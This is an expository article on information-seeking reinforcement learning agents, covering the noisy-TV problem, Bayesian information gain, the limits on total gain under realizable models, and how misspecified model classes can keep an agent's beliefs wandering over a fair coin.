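# How wrong world models can draw information-seeking agents back to noise

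## What information gain is and why it should ignore noise

An information-seeking agent is a program that chooses actions for what it can learn from them. Engineers build such agents for settings with little outside guidance, such as a maze that gives one point at the exit and nothing anywhere else. A learning program may never reach the exit by chance, so it has almost nothing to learn from. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, a number the agent computes at every step from its own observations. Statisticians use a similar idea to decide which experiment to run next.

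Prediction error is the oldest intrinsic reward and the easiest to compute. The agent's world model predicts what the agent will observe, given its actions. After each action, the agent compares the prediction with the observation, and the size of the error is its reward. The reward is high where the model predicts poorly, so the agent goes there and collects data. The model trains on the data, the error falls, and the agent moves on. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that this assumes the error for the same observations will fall as the model trains.

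### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose the maze contains a television with a button that switches it to a random image. Training can't improve the agent's predictions of the next image, so its prediction error stays higher in front of the screen than anywhere else in the maze. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore keeps pressing the button. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The randomness on the screen is irreducible noise, which no predictor could foresee however much data it had. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives an example without a screen, in which an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. Its error in predicting each pixel stays high, so it keeps watching the leaves even though they have no bearing on anything it does.

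*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and this problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The problem remained mostly a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents' reward was the surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that the world model gave to what came next. They saw no trouble with noise in video games, so they added a TV, and an action that changes the channel, to a simulated maze of nine rooms with a goal in the farthest one. The TV slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal reliably after long enough training.

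A better world model would not have fixed this. Burda and colleagues note that even with a perfect model, the expected reward is the entropy of the transition. Entropy is the average surprisal for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. It is one bit for a fair coin and about 20 bits for a screen that picks among a million equally likely images. An agent that maximises surprisal therefore seeks the transitions with the most entropy.

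*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests agents on a 30 by 30 grid in which 450 cells show the same pattern on every visit, while random cells show 200 fresh coin flips each time. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent rewarded for plain prediction error had an average error of 7.114 on the 450 learnable cells, compared with 2.348 for an agent that moved at random. The lowest error theoretically possible on the random cells is about 7.07, so the curious agent's model predicted the learnable cells about as poorly as the best possible model would predict noise.

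Some researchers have the agent predict only the features of the scene that its actions can affect. This excludes the leaves but not a television with a remote control, because the agent's button press sets off the noise. Others reward learning progress, the measured fall in prediction error after training on new data. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. Among the proposed solutions, information gain has the cleanest theory. It rewards the agent for changing its beliefs rather than for predicting badly.

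### Beliefs and how far they move

Take a coin whose probability of heads may be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. These three hypotheses are the agent's model class, the set of hypotheses about the world to which it can give any probability. Before the first flip the agent gives each of them probability 1/3. That is its prior. After an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the prior probability of each hypothesis h into a posterior probability:

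P(h | o) = P(h) × P(o | h) / P(o)

P(o | h) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(o) is the probability the agent assigned to the observation, which is the average of P(o | h) over all the hypotheses, weighted by belief. If the first flip lands heads, the agent's beliefs in heads probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 go from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The rule only multiplies the previous belief, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

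To measure how far the beliefs moved, one needs a way of comparing two probability distributions. The KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler, measures how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is measured in bits. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. If a coin is fair but a predictor always gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is 0.208 bits per flip. This is also the average rate at which evidence builds up for 1/2 over 3/4.

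Realised information gain is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, with the posterior as p. For that first head, it is 0.126 bits. Hou and colleagues use this definition, while *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) uses the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two can differ for a single observation, because a surprising result can make a confident agent less sure. Entropy then rises, which makes the second measure negative, but KL divergence is never negative. The two measures are equal when averaged over outcomes, weighted by the agent's own predictions.

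That average is the expected information gain. It is what an agent can use to choose, since it has to decide before it sees the outcome:

expected gain = Σ P(o) × KL(posterior after o ‖ prior)

The weights P(o) come from the agent's own model and not from the true frequencies in the world, which the agent doesn't know.

### Why known randomness cancels out

Bayes' rule says that the ratio of posterior to prior is P(o | h) / P(o). Put this ratio into the logarithm, and the expected gain becomes

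Σ P(h) × KL(P(o | h) ‖ P(o)),

the average divergence between what each hypothesis predicts and what the agent predicts by blending them all. Aslanides derives the formula in this form. An action is worth taking, on this measure, when the hypotheses disagree about what will follow. Splitting the logarithm in two gives a version that shows what happens to noise:

expected gain = entropy of the predicted observation − average entropy that remains once the hypothesis is known

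If every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible correctly describes the television with a million equally likely images, its prediction of the next image has an entropy of about 20 bits. Learning which hypothesis is true would not reduce that entropy, so the information gain is zero. Each press of the button therefore earns the agent about 20 bits if its reward is surprisal, but nothing if its reward is information gain. Information gain is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part (irreducible noise), which leaves the epistemic part, the uncertainty that more data could remove.

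The agent does not need to know in advance that something is noise, as long as "this is noise" is one of the hypotheses it can learn. For example, suppose the coin with three hypotheses is fair. The table shows the agent's state after equal numbers of heads and tails, with entropies and gains in bits. In a real run, the values would fluctuate around these.

| Flips so far | Belief in 1/2 | Entropy of the predicted flip | Average entropy once the hypothesis is known | Expected gain from the next flip |
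| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.887 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 0.899 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.9988 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.9999998 | 0.0000002 |

The coin is as unpredictable at flip 100 as at flip 1, and the entropy of the predicted flip stays at one bit throughout. The other entropy, the average that would remain if the agent knew the coin's bias, starts lower and rises towards one bit. At the start the agent thinks the coin may be biased, and a biased coin is easier to predict (0.811 bits per flip), so the agent expects to learn something from watching it. As its belief settles on 1/2, the expected gain falls towards zero. The total gain the agent can expect is also limited to its initial uncertainty about the bias, which here is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

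### The "Hooked on noise" experiment

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined the Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA), which maximises information gain over the long run, and showed that it does not treat noise as information. In a master's thesis at the Australian National University, Aslanides later compared it with two older designs in a small simulated world. As far as Aslanides knew, these experiments were the first to compare agents of this family in non-trivial settings.

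The older agents seek entropy. The Shannon agent's reward is the surprisal of each observation, the same quantity that Burda and colleagues used, and the Square agent's reward is minus the probability it had given to the observation. Both rewards are high for improbable observations. This is a sensible way to seek knowledge in a deterministic world, where an observation can only be uncertain if the agent does not yet know which hypothesis is true. In a world with randomness, observations can stay uncertain even after the agent knows the true hypothesis, so it can keep earning high rewards without learning anything.

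The standard world in the thesis is a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. One tile is a dispenser, which pays out with probability 0.75 at each step and otherwise looks like an empty tile. For the noise experiment, Aslanides added a tile next to the starting position that emits uniformly random observations. It draws them from an alphabet so large that each one is less probable than anything else the agent could expect to observe. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the noise tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent walked away and explored the maze as usual.

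How much this result proves depends on what the agent could believe about the tile. The description of the experiment does not name the model class, but the thesis describes only two in detail for these mazes. In the first, which Aslanides calls M_loc, the agent knows the maze's layout and how everything in it behaves, and is unsure only where the dispenser is. Each hypothesis is a copy of the maze with the dispenser on a different free tile. The second, M_Dirichlet, treats each tile separately as empty, wall, dispenser or trap, and has no type for a noise tile. The agent very probably used M_loc, since that is the thesis's usual choice for its demonstrations.

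If so, every hypothesis already included the noise tile with its correct probabilities. Whatever the tile emitted, every hypothesis assigned it the same probability, so the ratio in Bayes' rule was 1 and the posterior equalled the prior. The agent knew from the first step that the tile was noise, and the expected gain from watching it was zero before the agent had seen any random observations. The experiment soundly demonstrates the cancellation in the formula, but it is an easier case than the coin, where the agent had to learn which hypothesis was right.

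Another experiment in the thesis had no noise tile, but the entropy-seeking agents still found a source of noise. With M_loc, the only open question is where the dispenser is. Once an agent finds it, the dispenser's random payouts are the only thing in the maze it cannot predict, so the Shannon and Square agents stay there. KL-KSA has no information left to gain, and it wanders because the program breaks ties at random. After 200 steps it had visited 77% of the reachable tiles on average, against 66% for each of the other two, with a large spread between runs. With M_Dirichlet, where finding one dispenser gives no information about the other tiles, KL-KSA visited 99%, the Square agent 87% and the Shannon agent 73%. (Aslanides suspects that part of the Shannon agent's low score comes from a planning problem peculiar to its unbounded reward.) KL-KSA followed the same rule in both cases, and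 only the change of model class turned its aimless walk into an almost complete search.

### When "this is noise" is not among the hypotheses

A problem is realizable if the agent's model class contains the true process, noise included, and gives it a prior probability above zero. A model class that does not contain the true process is misspecified. The coin with three hypotheses is realizable because the coin is fair and one of the hypotheses is that heads has probability 1/2. The noise experiment was also realizable if the agent had M_loc. Aslanides says the only strong assumption in the set-up of these agents is that the model class contains the true environment.

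The assumption is harder to meet in practice than in theory. Orseau and colleagues concentrate on a class that contains every random process a computer could simulate, and it is hard to think of a noise source outside it. But no computer can do the calculations for that class, and the classes used in working agents are far smaller. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) considered letting the agent be unsure about the whole layout of its maze. With only two types of tile, a 6 by 6 grid has 2³⁶ possible layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many to hold in memory. They instead used a class called M_loc, which has at most 100 hypotheses for a 10 by 10 grid. Anyone who builds a working agent has to leave out most possible worlds, and the real one may be among them.

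Burda and colleagues remarked in passing that, for agents that seek prediction error, an impoverished model class can cause the same trouble as real randomness, because a world that the model cannot represent stays unpredictable. Information gain is supposed to be safe from the noisy TV because it subtracts the randomness that the agent knows about. But the agent uses its own hypotheses to compute both that randomness and the average over outcomes. If its hypotheses for the fair coin leave out 1/2, the agent still updates its beliefs after each flip and computes an expected gain for the next one, but it cannot conclude that the coin is fair. Does the expected gain still fall to zero, and if it does, has the agent stopped for the right reason?

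## Why total information gain is limited, and what the limit assumes

In a realizable problem, where the true process is among the agent's hypotheses, the total information that the agent can expect to gain is limited. Its expected gain therefore has to fall towards zero, and as it does, the agent's predictions become correct. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove this in a short chain of lemmas in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. The proof first limits the total gain that the agent expects by its own predictions, and this step holds whether or not the model class is right. Realizability is needed only when the proof moves from those predictions to the real world.

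### The total that the agent expects

Let w(h) be the agent's prior probability for hypothesis h. Suppose we draw one hypothesis at random, with probability w(h), and let it generate all the observations. The agent's predictions give the correct probabilities for this process because they weight the hypotheses in the same way. Averaging over the agent's predictions is therefore the same as averaging over worlds drawn from its prior.

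Now take a world where h is true and follow the agent's belief in h. Each observation multiplies that belief by some ratio. The expected gain from a step is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the worlds and their observations. (Bayes' rule gives P(o) × P(h | o) = P(h) × P(o | h), which turns one average into the other.) Over many steps the logarithms add up. Each intermediate belief cancels, since it is the end of one step and the start of the next, and only the first and last beliefs remain:

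expected total gain = Σ w(h) × average of log₂ [final belief in h / w(h)]

The average is over the observations that h would generate. No belief can be greater than 1, so the logarithm is at most log₂ [1 / w(h)], and

expected total gain ≤ Σ w(h) × log₂ [1 / w(h)] = Ent(w)

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start about which hypothesis is true. The agent can't expect to remove more uncertainty than it starts with.

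For the coin with three hypotheses, Ent(w) is 1.58 bits. The agent expects to gain 0.126 bits from the first flip and 0.106 from the second, for a total of 0.231 bits (the figures are rounded). This matches the expected drop in the entropy of its beliefs, from 1.585 bits at the start to an average of 1.353 after two flips.

The limit applies to the average across runs, not to each run. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the agent gains 0.126 bits and then 0.139, for a total of 0.264. Its beliefs end at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which is only 0.014 bits from where they started. The total is larger because the second flip moved the beliefs most of the way back, and that move also counted as a gain.

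If the model class is infinite, the prior's entropy may be infinite too, so the prior has to be chosen carefully. Cohen and colleagues include every environment that a computer program could simulate, and give shorter programs more weight. The weights fall slightly faster with program length than is usual in this field, which keeps the entropy finite.

The argument so far does not depend on how the coin actually behaves. An agent that believes the coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and considers no other possibility, correctly expects, given these beliefs, to gain at most one bit in total. But that forecast averages over only those two possibilities. If the coin is actually fair, the total may be different.

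### From the agent's predictions to the real world

Let μ be the process that really generates the observations. The agent's blended prediction gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, because μ is one of the hypotheses in the blend and the others cannot contribute less than zero. With a fair coin, for example, ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1024. An agent that gives the fair coin a prior of 1/3 must therefore give ten heads at least 1/3072. (In fact it gives them about 0.019, mainly because it also considers a coin that lands heads three times in four.)

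The same holds for the average of any quantity that is never negative. If the real world would yield a total gain of G bits on average, the agent must expect at least w(μ) × G bits by its own predictions. But it can't expect more than Ent(w), so

real expected total gain ≤ Ent(w) / w(μ)

For the three-hypothesis coin, the limit is 1.58 bits divided by 1/3, or 4.75 bits. If the agent watches the coin forever, its total information gain averages 1.58 bits across the three possible coins, so the three totals add up to 4.75 bits. One coin could reach the limit only if it accounted for that entire sum. The fair coin's total must be lower, because the agent also gains information from the biased coins.

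The limit applies to both the gains the agent predicts and those it records, because neither can be negative and both have the same average under the agent's own predictions. The same argument does not work for the fall in entropy. That fall can be negative, so the other hypotheses could contribute less than zero to the average.

A low prior for the truth weakens the limit. The table shows this for the fair coin when the agent divides the rest of its belief equally between 1/4 and 3/4.

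| Prior probability of 1/2 | Prior entropy (bits) | Limit on the real expected total gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 1.58 | 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 13.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 107 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1,010 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

The agent would actually gain less than 1,010 bits. If heads and tails come up equally often, each flip adds an average of 0.208 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis, so even with a prior of 0.001 it catches up with its two rivals after about 44 flips. The expected information gain from each flip is at most one bit, and usually much less. The limit in the table grows in proportion to 1 / w(μ), but the number of flips the true hypothesis needs to catch up grows only with the logarithm of 1 / w(μ).

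The limit also tightens as the agent learns, because the same calculation applies at any later time, with the agent's current beliefs as the prior. After 20 heads and 20 tails, the agent that began with three equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 0.06 bits in total from all future flips.

### When the true process has a prior of zero

In the last row of the table, the agent's model class is misspecified. Before the division, the inequality is

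w(μ) × real expected total gain ≤ Ent(w)

When w(μ) = 0, the left side is zero for any finite gain, so the inequality holds but places no limit on the gain. The gain may still be finite, or even small.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent believes its probability of heads is either 3/4 or 9/10. Both hypotheses are wrong, but 3/4 is much nearer to the truth. If each has a prior of 1/2, the odds for 3/4 over 9/10 reach about 1,540 to 1 after ten heads and ten tails. The agent's beliefs settle, and the expected information gain falls to almost nothing, as it would in a realizable problem. But if the two hypotheses are 1/4 and 3/4, they are equally far from the truth, and the agent's beliefs can go back and forth between them. Whether information gain dies out in a misspecified model class therefore depends on the hypotheses and the world.

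### Has the agent stopped for the right reason?

The agent in the proof is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It usually takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward, given its current beliefs. Occasionally it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of m steps chosen for the largest expected information gain. The probability of taking such a step, ρ, is a constant η times the expedition's expected information gain, capped at 1 / [m²(m + 1)] so that the probabilities for all the expeditions don't add up to more than 1.

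Inq does not commit itself to an expedition in advance. To finish one it must choose it again at each of the m steps, which happens with probability ρᵐ. The expected gain of the expedition is at least ρ / η, so on average Inq collects at least ρᵐ⁺¹ / η bits from it. But the total it can collect is limited. Expeditions that start at different times can overlap, and the proof allows for this with a factor of m:

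real expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over all time ≤ m × η × Ent(w) / w(μ)

For one-step expeditions with η = 1, and an agent with the same prior entropy and the same prior probability for the truth as in the coin example, the squares of ρ add up to at most 4.75 on average. The expected number of steps at which Inq has at least a 10% chance of taking a one-step expedition is therefore at most 475, even over an endless life. Its exploration fades to zero with probability 1.

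An agent could also stop exploring because it had become certain of something false. To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues show that the belief in the true process, μ, can't shrink to zero. They use the reciprocal of that belief. When the observations come from μ, the expected reciprocal after the next observation equals the current one. For the fair coin, the reciprocal starts at 3. After two flips it is 3.5 if they landed the same way and 2.5 if they differed. These cases are equally likely, so the average is still 3. By the martingale convergence theorem, a quantity with this property that is never negative settles at a finite value with probability 1, so the belief cannot fall to zero. The chance that the belief in the fair coin ever drops to 1/30 or lower is at most 10%.

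The last step connects the gain to the predictions. Expected gain is a belief-weighted average of each hypothesis's divergence from the blend, so the term for the true process can't be larger than the whole:

current belief in μ × KL(true predictions ‖ agent's predictions) ≤ expected gain

If the expected gain goes to zero while the belief in μ stays above some positive level, the divergence must also go to zero. For instance, after 20 heads and 20 tails, the expected gain is 0.0012 bits, which guarantees that the agent's probability for heads is within 0.035 of the true one.

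Inq always looks for the most informative expedition. When even that one would yield no information, neither would any other plan, so the agent's predictions are correct for every plan of a given length. Orseau and colleagues had already proved this kind of result for KL-KSA, which learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An ordinary Bayesian agent has no such guarantee. It learns the consequences of its own behaviour, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that in general it does not learn about actions it never tries.

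If the true process is not among the hypotheses, this argument fails at the same point as the limit did. The belief in μ is then always zero, so the inequality holds however wrong the predictions are. For example, the agent that chose between 3/4 and 9/10 has no more information to gain, yet it is practically certain that a fair coin lands heads three times in four.

### How much the assumption asks

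Cohen and colleagues call the assumption "very unassuming" for the class of all computable environments, but they point out that no computable agent can match their result for that whole class.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, are more open about what their limit assumes. Their agent, BoMAI, lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode whenever it explores, and it learns about the mentor as well as the world. The chance of exploring is again proportional to the expected gain, and the squares of that chance again have a finite expected sum. Here, though, the limit on the sum is divided by the prior probability of the true world multiplied by the prior probability of the mentor's true way of acting. If each of these is one in a thousand, the division makes the limit a million times larger. Assuming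 that both priors are above zero requires huge model classes, and the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Part of their case for the agent's safety is an argument that it needs its mentor less and less over time, and this argument depends on the same assumption.

In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain a further difficulty for an agent that is part of the world. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, so it would have to be as large as the agent that is supposed to hold it. Other learning agents also make modelling harder, since each has to model the others while they model it. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which assumes realizability throughout, constructs a model class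 that includes the other agents' true behaviour. But a computer can only approximate this class. Its answers eventually become right, but there is no way to tell when they have.

### Hypotheses on a continuous scale

The limit also needs to change for models with continuous parameters, even when they are correct. Suppose the agent starts by treating every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each single value then has a prior of zero, and specifying one exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the formula Ent(w) / w(μ) can't be used. The problem is still realizable in a natural sense, because the agent gives positive probability to every range of values around the true one.

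*Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) derives how the total grows in such cases. It compares the agent's blended predictions with those of a predictor that knows the true parameters. For a model with d parameters, the KL divergence between the two over n observations is about (d/2) log n plus a constant. Averaged over the prior, this divergence equals the agent's expected total information gain, so the total grows without limit as n increases.

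With n observations, one can usually estimate a parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√n. The data therefore pick out one of roughly √n distinguishable values, which takes log₂ √n bits, or half of log₂ n. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives this intuitive argument and proves that the same growth is an upper limit when the observations depend on one another or the process changes over time, provided that the true process is in the model class and some technical conditions hold.

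For the coin with a continuous bias, the expected total information gain is about 2.7 bits after 100 flips, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. The gain from the nth flip falls in proportion to 1/n, from about 0.007 bits at flip 100 to less than a millionth of a bit at flip 1,000,000. So an agent that compares the coin with anything else it could learn about will soon leave it for something else.

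In larger models the total can keep growing for a long time. For example, if a world has 100 states and the agent has to learn the probability of moving from each state to every other, the model has 9,900 free parameters, since the probabilities out of each state must add up to 1. Once the agent has visited all the states many times, every doubling of its data brings about 4,950 more bits. The agent is really learning here, and its model is correct, so a rising total is not enough to show that a model is wrong. One has to look at the rate, because in a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, the average gain per observation after n observations goes to zero roughly like (log n)/n.

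### Prediction without the true hypothesis

One guarantee survives when the model class is misspecified. The agent's blended prediction gives any sequence of observations at least w(h) times the probability that h gives it, for each h in the class. This is the inequality that led to the limit, with one of the agent's own hypotheses in place of the true process. Taking logarithms gives

agent's total surprisal ≤ total surprisal of h + log₂ [1 / w(h)]

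The agent's total loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the total loss of the best predictor in the class. This bounded-loss property holds for every sequence, regardless of its length or what produced it.

Suppose the agent faces the fair coin again, with 3/4 and 9/10 as its two hypotheses and a prior of 1/2 for each. Over 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the total surprisal of the hypothesis 3/4 is 1,207.5 bits. The agent's total is at most one bit more, so it predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis. But that hypothesis predicts badly. A predictor that knows the coin is fair has a total of 1,000 bits, so the agent is over 200 bits behind, and the gap grows by an average of 0.208 bits per flip.

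Demski and Garrabrant use the property to argue that Bayesian reasoning still makes sense without realizability, as a way of dividing trust among experts. They add that it can go wrong when used for more than this. For example, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and an agent may fail to identify what causes what. AIXI is an idealised agent that seeks reward with a prior over all computer programs. According to MIRI's essay, the existing proofs that AIXI or a modified version of it acts well all assume realizability.

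Bounded loss also does little to make an agent settle on one of two hypotheses that predict equally well. Their total losses stay close together, so moving belief from one to the other and back adds almost no loss. The agent can therefore predict as well as its model class allows while its beliefs never settle, and it records an information gain each time they move.

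## Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

The agent watching a fair coin allows only two probabilities of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, which are equally far from the truth. It gives each a prior of 1/2, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty.

The agent's first prediction is exactly right, because an equal blend of 1/4 and 3/4 gives heads a probability of 1/2. Its predictions get worse once it starts to learn. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes the same problem with two bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The data come from an equal mixture of the two, but the agent believes they all come from one or the other. Its predictions also start out perfect and get worse as it updates on good data.

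### Beliefs that never settle

A head is three times as likely under 3/4 as under 1/4, so each head multiplies the odds for 3/4 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead of heads over tails. A lead of two means odds of 9 to 1, and a lead of four means 81 to 1. Each flip of a fair coin is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so the lead follows a simple random walk.

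Such a walk tends to move far from zero, and its average distance after n flips is about 0.8√n. After 10,000 flips, a typical lead is 80 and the odds are a 39-digit number to one. But with probability 1, the walk also returns to zero infinitely often. However certain the agent becomes, it will later return to the even odds it started with.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the beliefs of an agent with a wrong model concentrate on a set of hypotheses. This set may have more than one member, whereas with a correct model it contains only the truth. Berk also gives an example in which the beliefs never settle within the set.

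Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved that if two different models are equally wrong, a large data set will make the agent almost certain of one of them, and which one is a matter of chance. The agent becomes certain more slowly when the hypotheses are close together. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated this for a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. The chance that the agent is still less than 99% sure of either is 27% after 1,000 flips, 8.8% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. For hypotheses of 1/4 and 3/4, it is about 4% after 10,000 flips.

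In *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, Giordano (2025) attributes the false certainty to multiplying a small sampling error by the number of flips, n. The total evidence for one hypothesis over the other is n times the average evidence per flip. For tied hypotheses the true average is zero, but the average in a real sample is typically off by about 1/√n, so the total is off by about √n. Giordano doubts that one can just remove the factor n, because it also lets an agent detect very small real differences between hypotheses.

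### The total information gain

The expected gain from a flip is largest at even odds and shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. The table compares this expected gain with the realised gain averaged over a fair coin's two outcomes. The last column gives the agent's probability that the odds will ever be even again. The true probability is 1 in every row.

| Odds | Expected gain (bits) | Average realised gain (bits) | Agent's probability of a return to even odds |
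| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.50 |
| 3:1 | 0.143 | 0.156 | 0.50 |
| 9:1 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.20 |
| 27:1 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| 81:1 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

The total depends on how often the agent is at each level of the odds. After an even number of flips n, the probability of even odds is about √(2/(πn)). Summing this over the even numbers up to N gives about √(2N/π) expected visits to even odds, or about 80 in the first 10,000 flips. The levels near zero get almost as many visits each.

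Every visit to a level brings the gain in the table. The levels come in pairs, since the agent can favour either hypothesis, so one visit to each of them would bring

0.189 + 2 × (0.143 + 0.070 + 0.027 + 0.010 + …) ≈ 0.70 bits

Multiplying by the number of visits gives

total expected gain ≈ 0.70 × √(2n/π) ≈ 0.56√n bits

For 10,000 flips this comes to 56 bits, or about 55 after allowing for slightly fewer visits to the levels further out. The realised gain is higher, at about 62 bits. The question has only one bit of uncertainty to resolve, yet the total keeps growing for as long as the agent watches. The limit Ent(w)/w(μ) does not cap the total, because the fair coin has a prior of zero.

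The agent never forecasts anything like this. At every moment, it expects to gain no more from all future flips together than its remaining uncertainty, which is about a fifth of a bit at odds of 27 to 1. It is wrong because it thinks its current favourite is probably true and will keep its lead. It gives a return to even odds from there a probability of 7%, but the return is certain and restores the full bit of uncertainty. The agent's confidence in its favourite also explains why the realised gain exceeds the expected gain. Flips against the favourite are the most informative, and they happen more often than the agent predicts.

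The gain per flip still falls on average in proportion to 1/√n, from about 0.028 bits at flip 100 to 0.0028 at flip 10,000. For the agent that treats every bias as possible, the gain falls as 1/n and is only 0.00007 bits at flip 10,000. A declining gain therefore doesn't prove that the agent is learning something true. The gain is also uneven. Most flips yield almost nothing, but whenever the odds return to even, the next flip yields 0.189 bits, as much as the first.

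### An agent that can walk away

These totals assume that the agent keeps watching the coin. An agent that is free to choose can leave when its beliefs are lopsided, and its odds then stay fixed while it is away. The walk takes K² flips on average to get K steps from zero, so the agent first reaches odds of 81 to 1, four steps from zero, after an average of 16 flips. It is then nearly 99% sure of something false, and it leaves for anything that offers more than 0.01 bits. It returns when everything else it could learn about offers less than that. But even for an alternative worth only a millionth of a bit, it would leave after 169 flips on average, so a single coin attracts an agent only weakly when there are other things to learn.

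A television screen is different because it has many pixels. Suppose there are a million, each black or white at random in every frame, and the agent believes that each pixel has its own probability of being white, either 1/4 or 3/4. The odds for the pixels wander independently, so at any moment some are near even, and the expected gains from all the pixels add up to a steady total. After 10,000 frames the agent expects about 2,800 bits from the next one, and the whole screen never looks settled at once. The agent began with a million bits of uncertainty about the screen and has by then collected about 55 million bits. If it had also considered 1/2 for each pixel, it would have lost interest long before.

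### One closest hypothesis

A wrong model class does not always have this effect. The agent that chose between 3/4 and 9/10 settled on 3/4 and lost interest. The same can happen when the hypotheses lie on opposite sides of the truth. If they are 0.4 and 0.75, their KL divergences from the fair coin are 0.029 and 0.208 bits per flip, so the evidence for 0.4 over 0.75 grows by an average of 0.178 bits per flip. The agent never learns that the coin is fair, but after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds favor 0.4 by about 230,000 to 1, and it expects to learn less than two millionths of a bit from the next flip.

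The beliefs settle only if one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others. After n flips, the evidence for one hypothesis over another is n times the difference between their KL divergences from the truth, plus a random part that grows like √n. Any difference in divergence eventually outweighs the random part, but if the divergences are equal, only the random part is left and the beliefs keep shifting.

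Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that this convergence also holds for many infinite model classes. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the agent gives some prior probability to the hypotheses very near the closest one, and that the class is not too complex, in a technical sense. Under these conditions, the agent's belief in everything outside any small neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis goes to zero. Jewson (2026) notes in a review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, that the influence of the prior decreases as the data grow, but the effect of a misspecified model generally does not.

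The hypothesis that best describes one activity may describe another badly. For an agent that chooses its own observations, the closest hypothesis therefore depends on what the agent does, which depends on its beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes that Berk's result describes where such an agent ends up if its behaviour settles down, but cannot establish whether it will.

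### How common are ties?

One can object that the example depends on a coincidence. With hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.76, or a very slightly bent coin, one hypothesis would have been closest and the agent would have settled on it. Kleijn and van der Vaart called their own example of a tie "somewhat artificial" and knew of no more interesting one in the area they were studying. Huggins and Miller agree that an exact tie is unlikely in practice.

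The objection is right about exact ties between arbitrary numbers, but a near-tie can keep an agent busy for a long time. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.51 and the hypotheses are still 1/4 and 3/4. The agent will eventually settle on 3/4, which is now the closer hypothesis. Before then, the expected number of visits to even odds is 50, and the agent's expected gains add up to about 34 bits. If the true probability is 0.501, they add up to about 350 bits. Both totals are finite, but they far exceed the one bit that the question is worth.

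Yang and Zhu give a similar warning about certainty. They compared two hypotheses about a fair coin, 0.42 and 0.6, of which 0.42 is closer to the truth. After 1,000 flips, 14.8% of data sets gave the worse hypothesis a probability above 99%. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1% from 36 flips to 11,611. They did not find this problem when both hypotheses erred in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do. It arises when the hypotheses are on opposite sides of the truth, because a chance excess of heads or tails then supports one and counts against the other.

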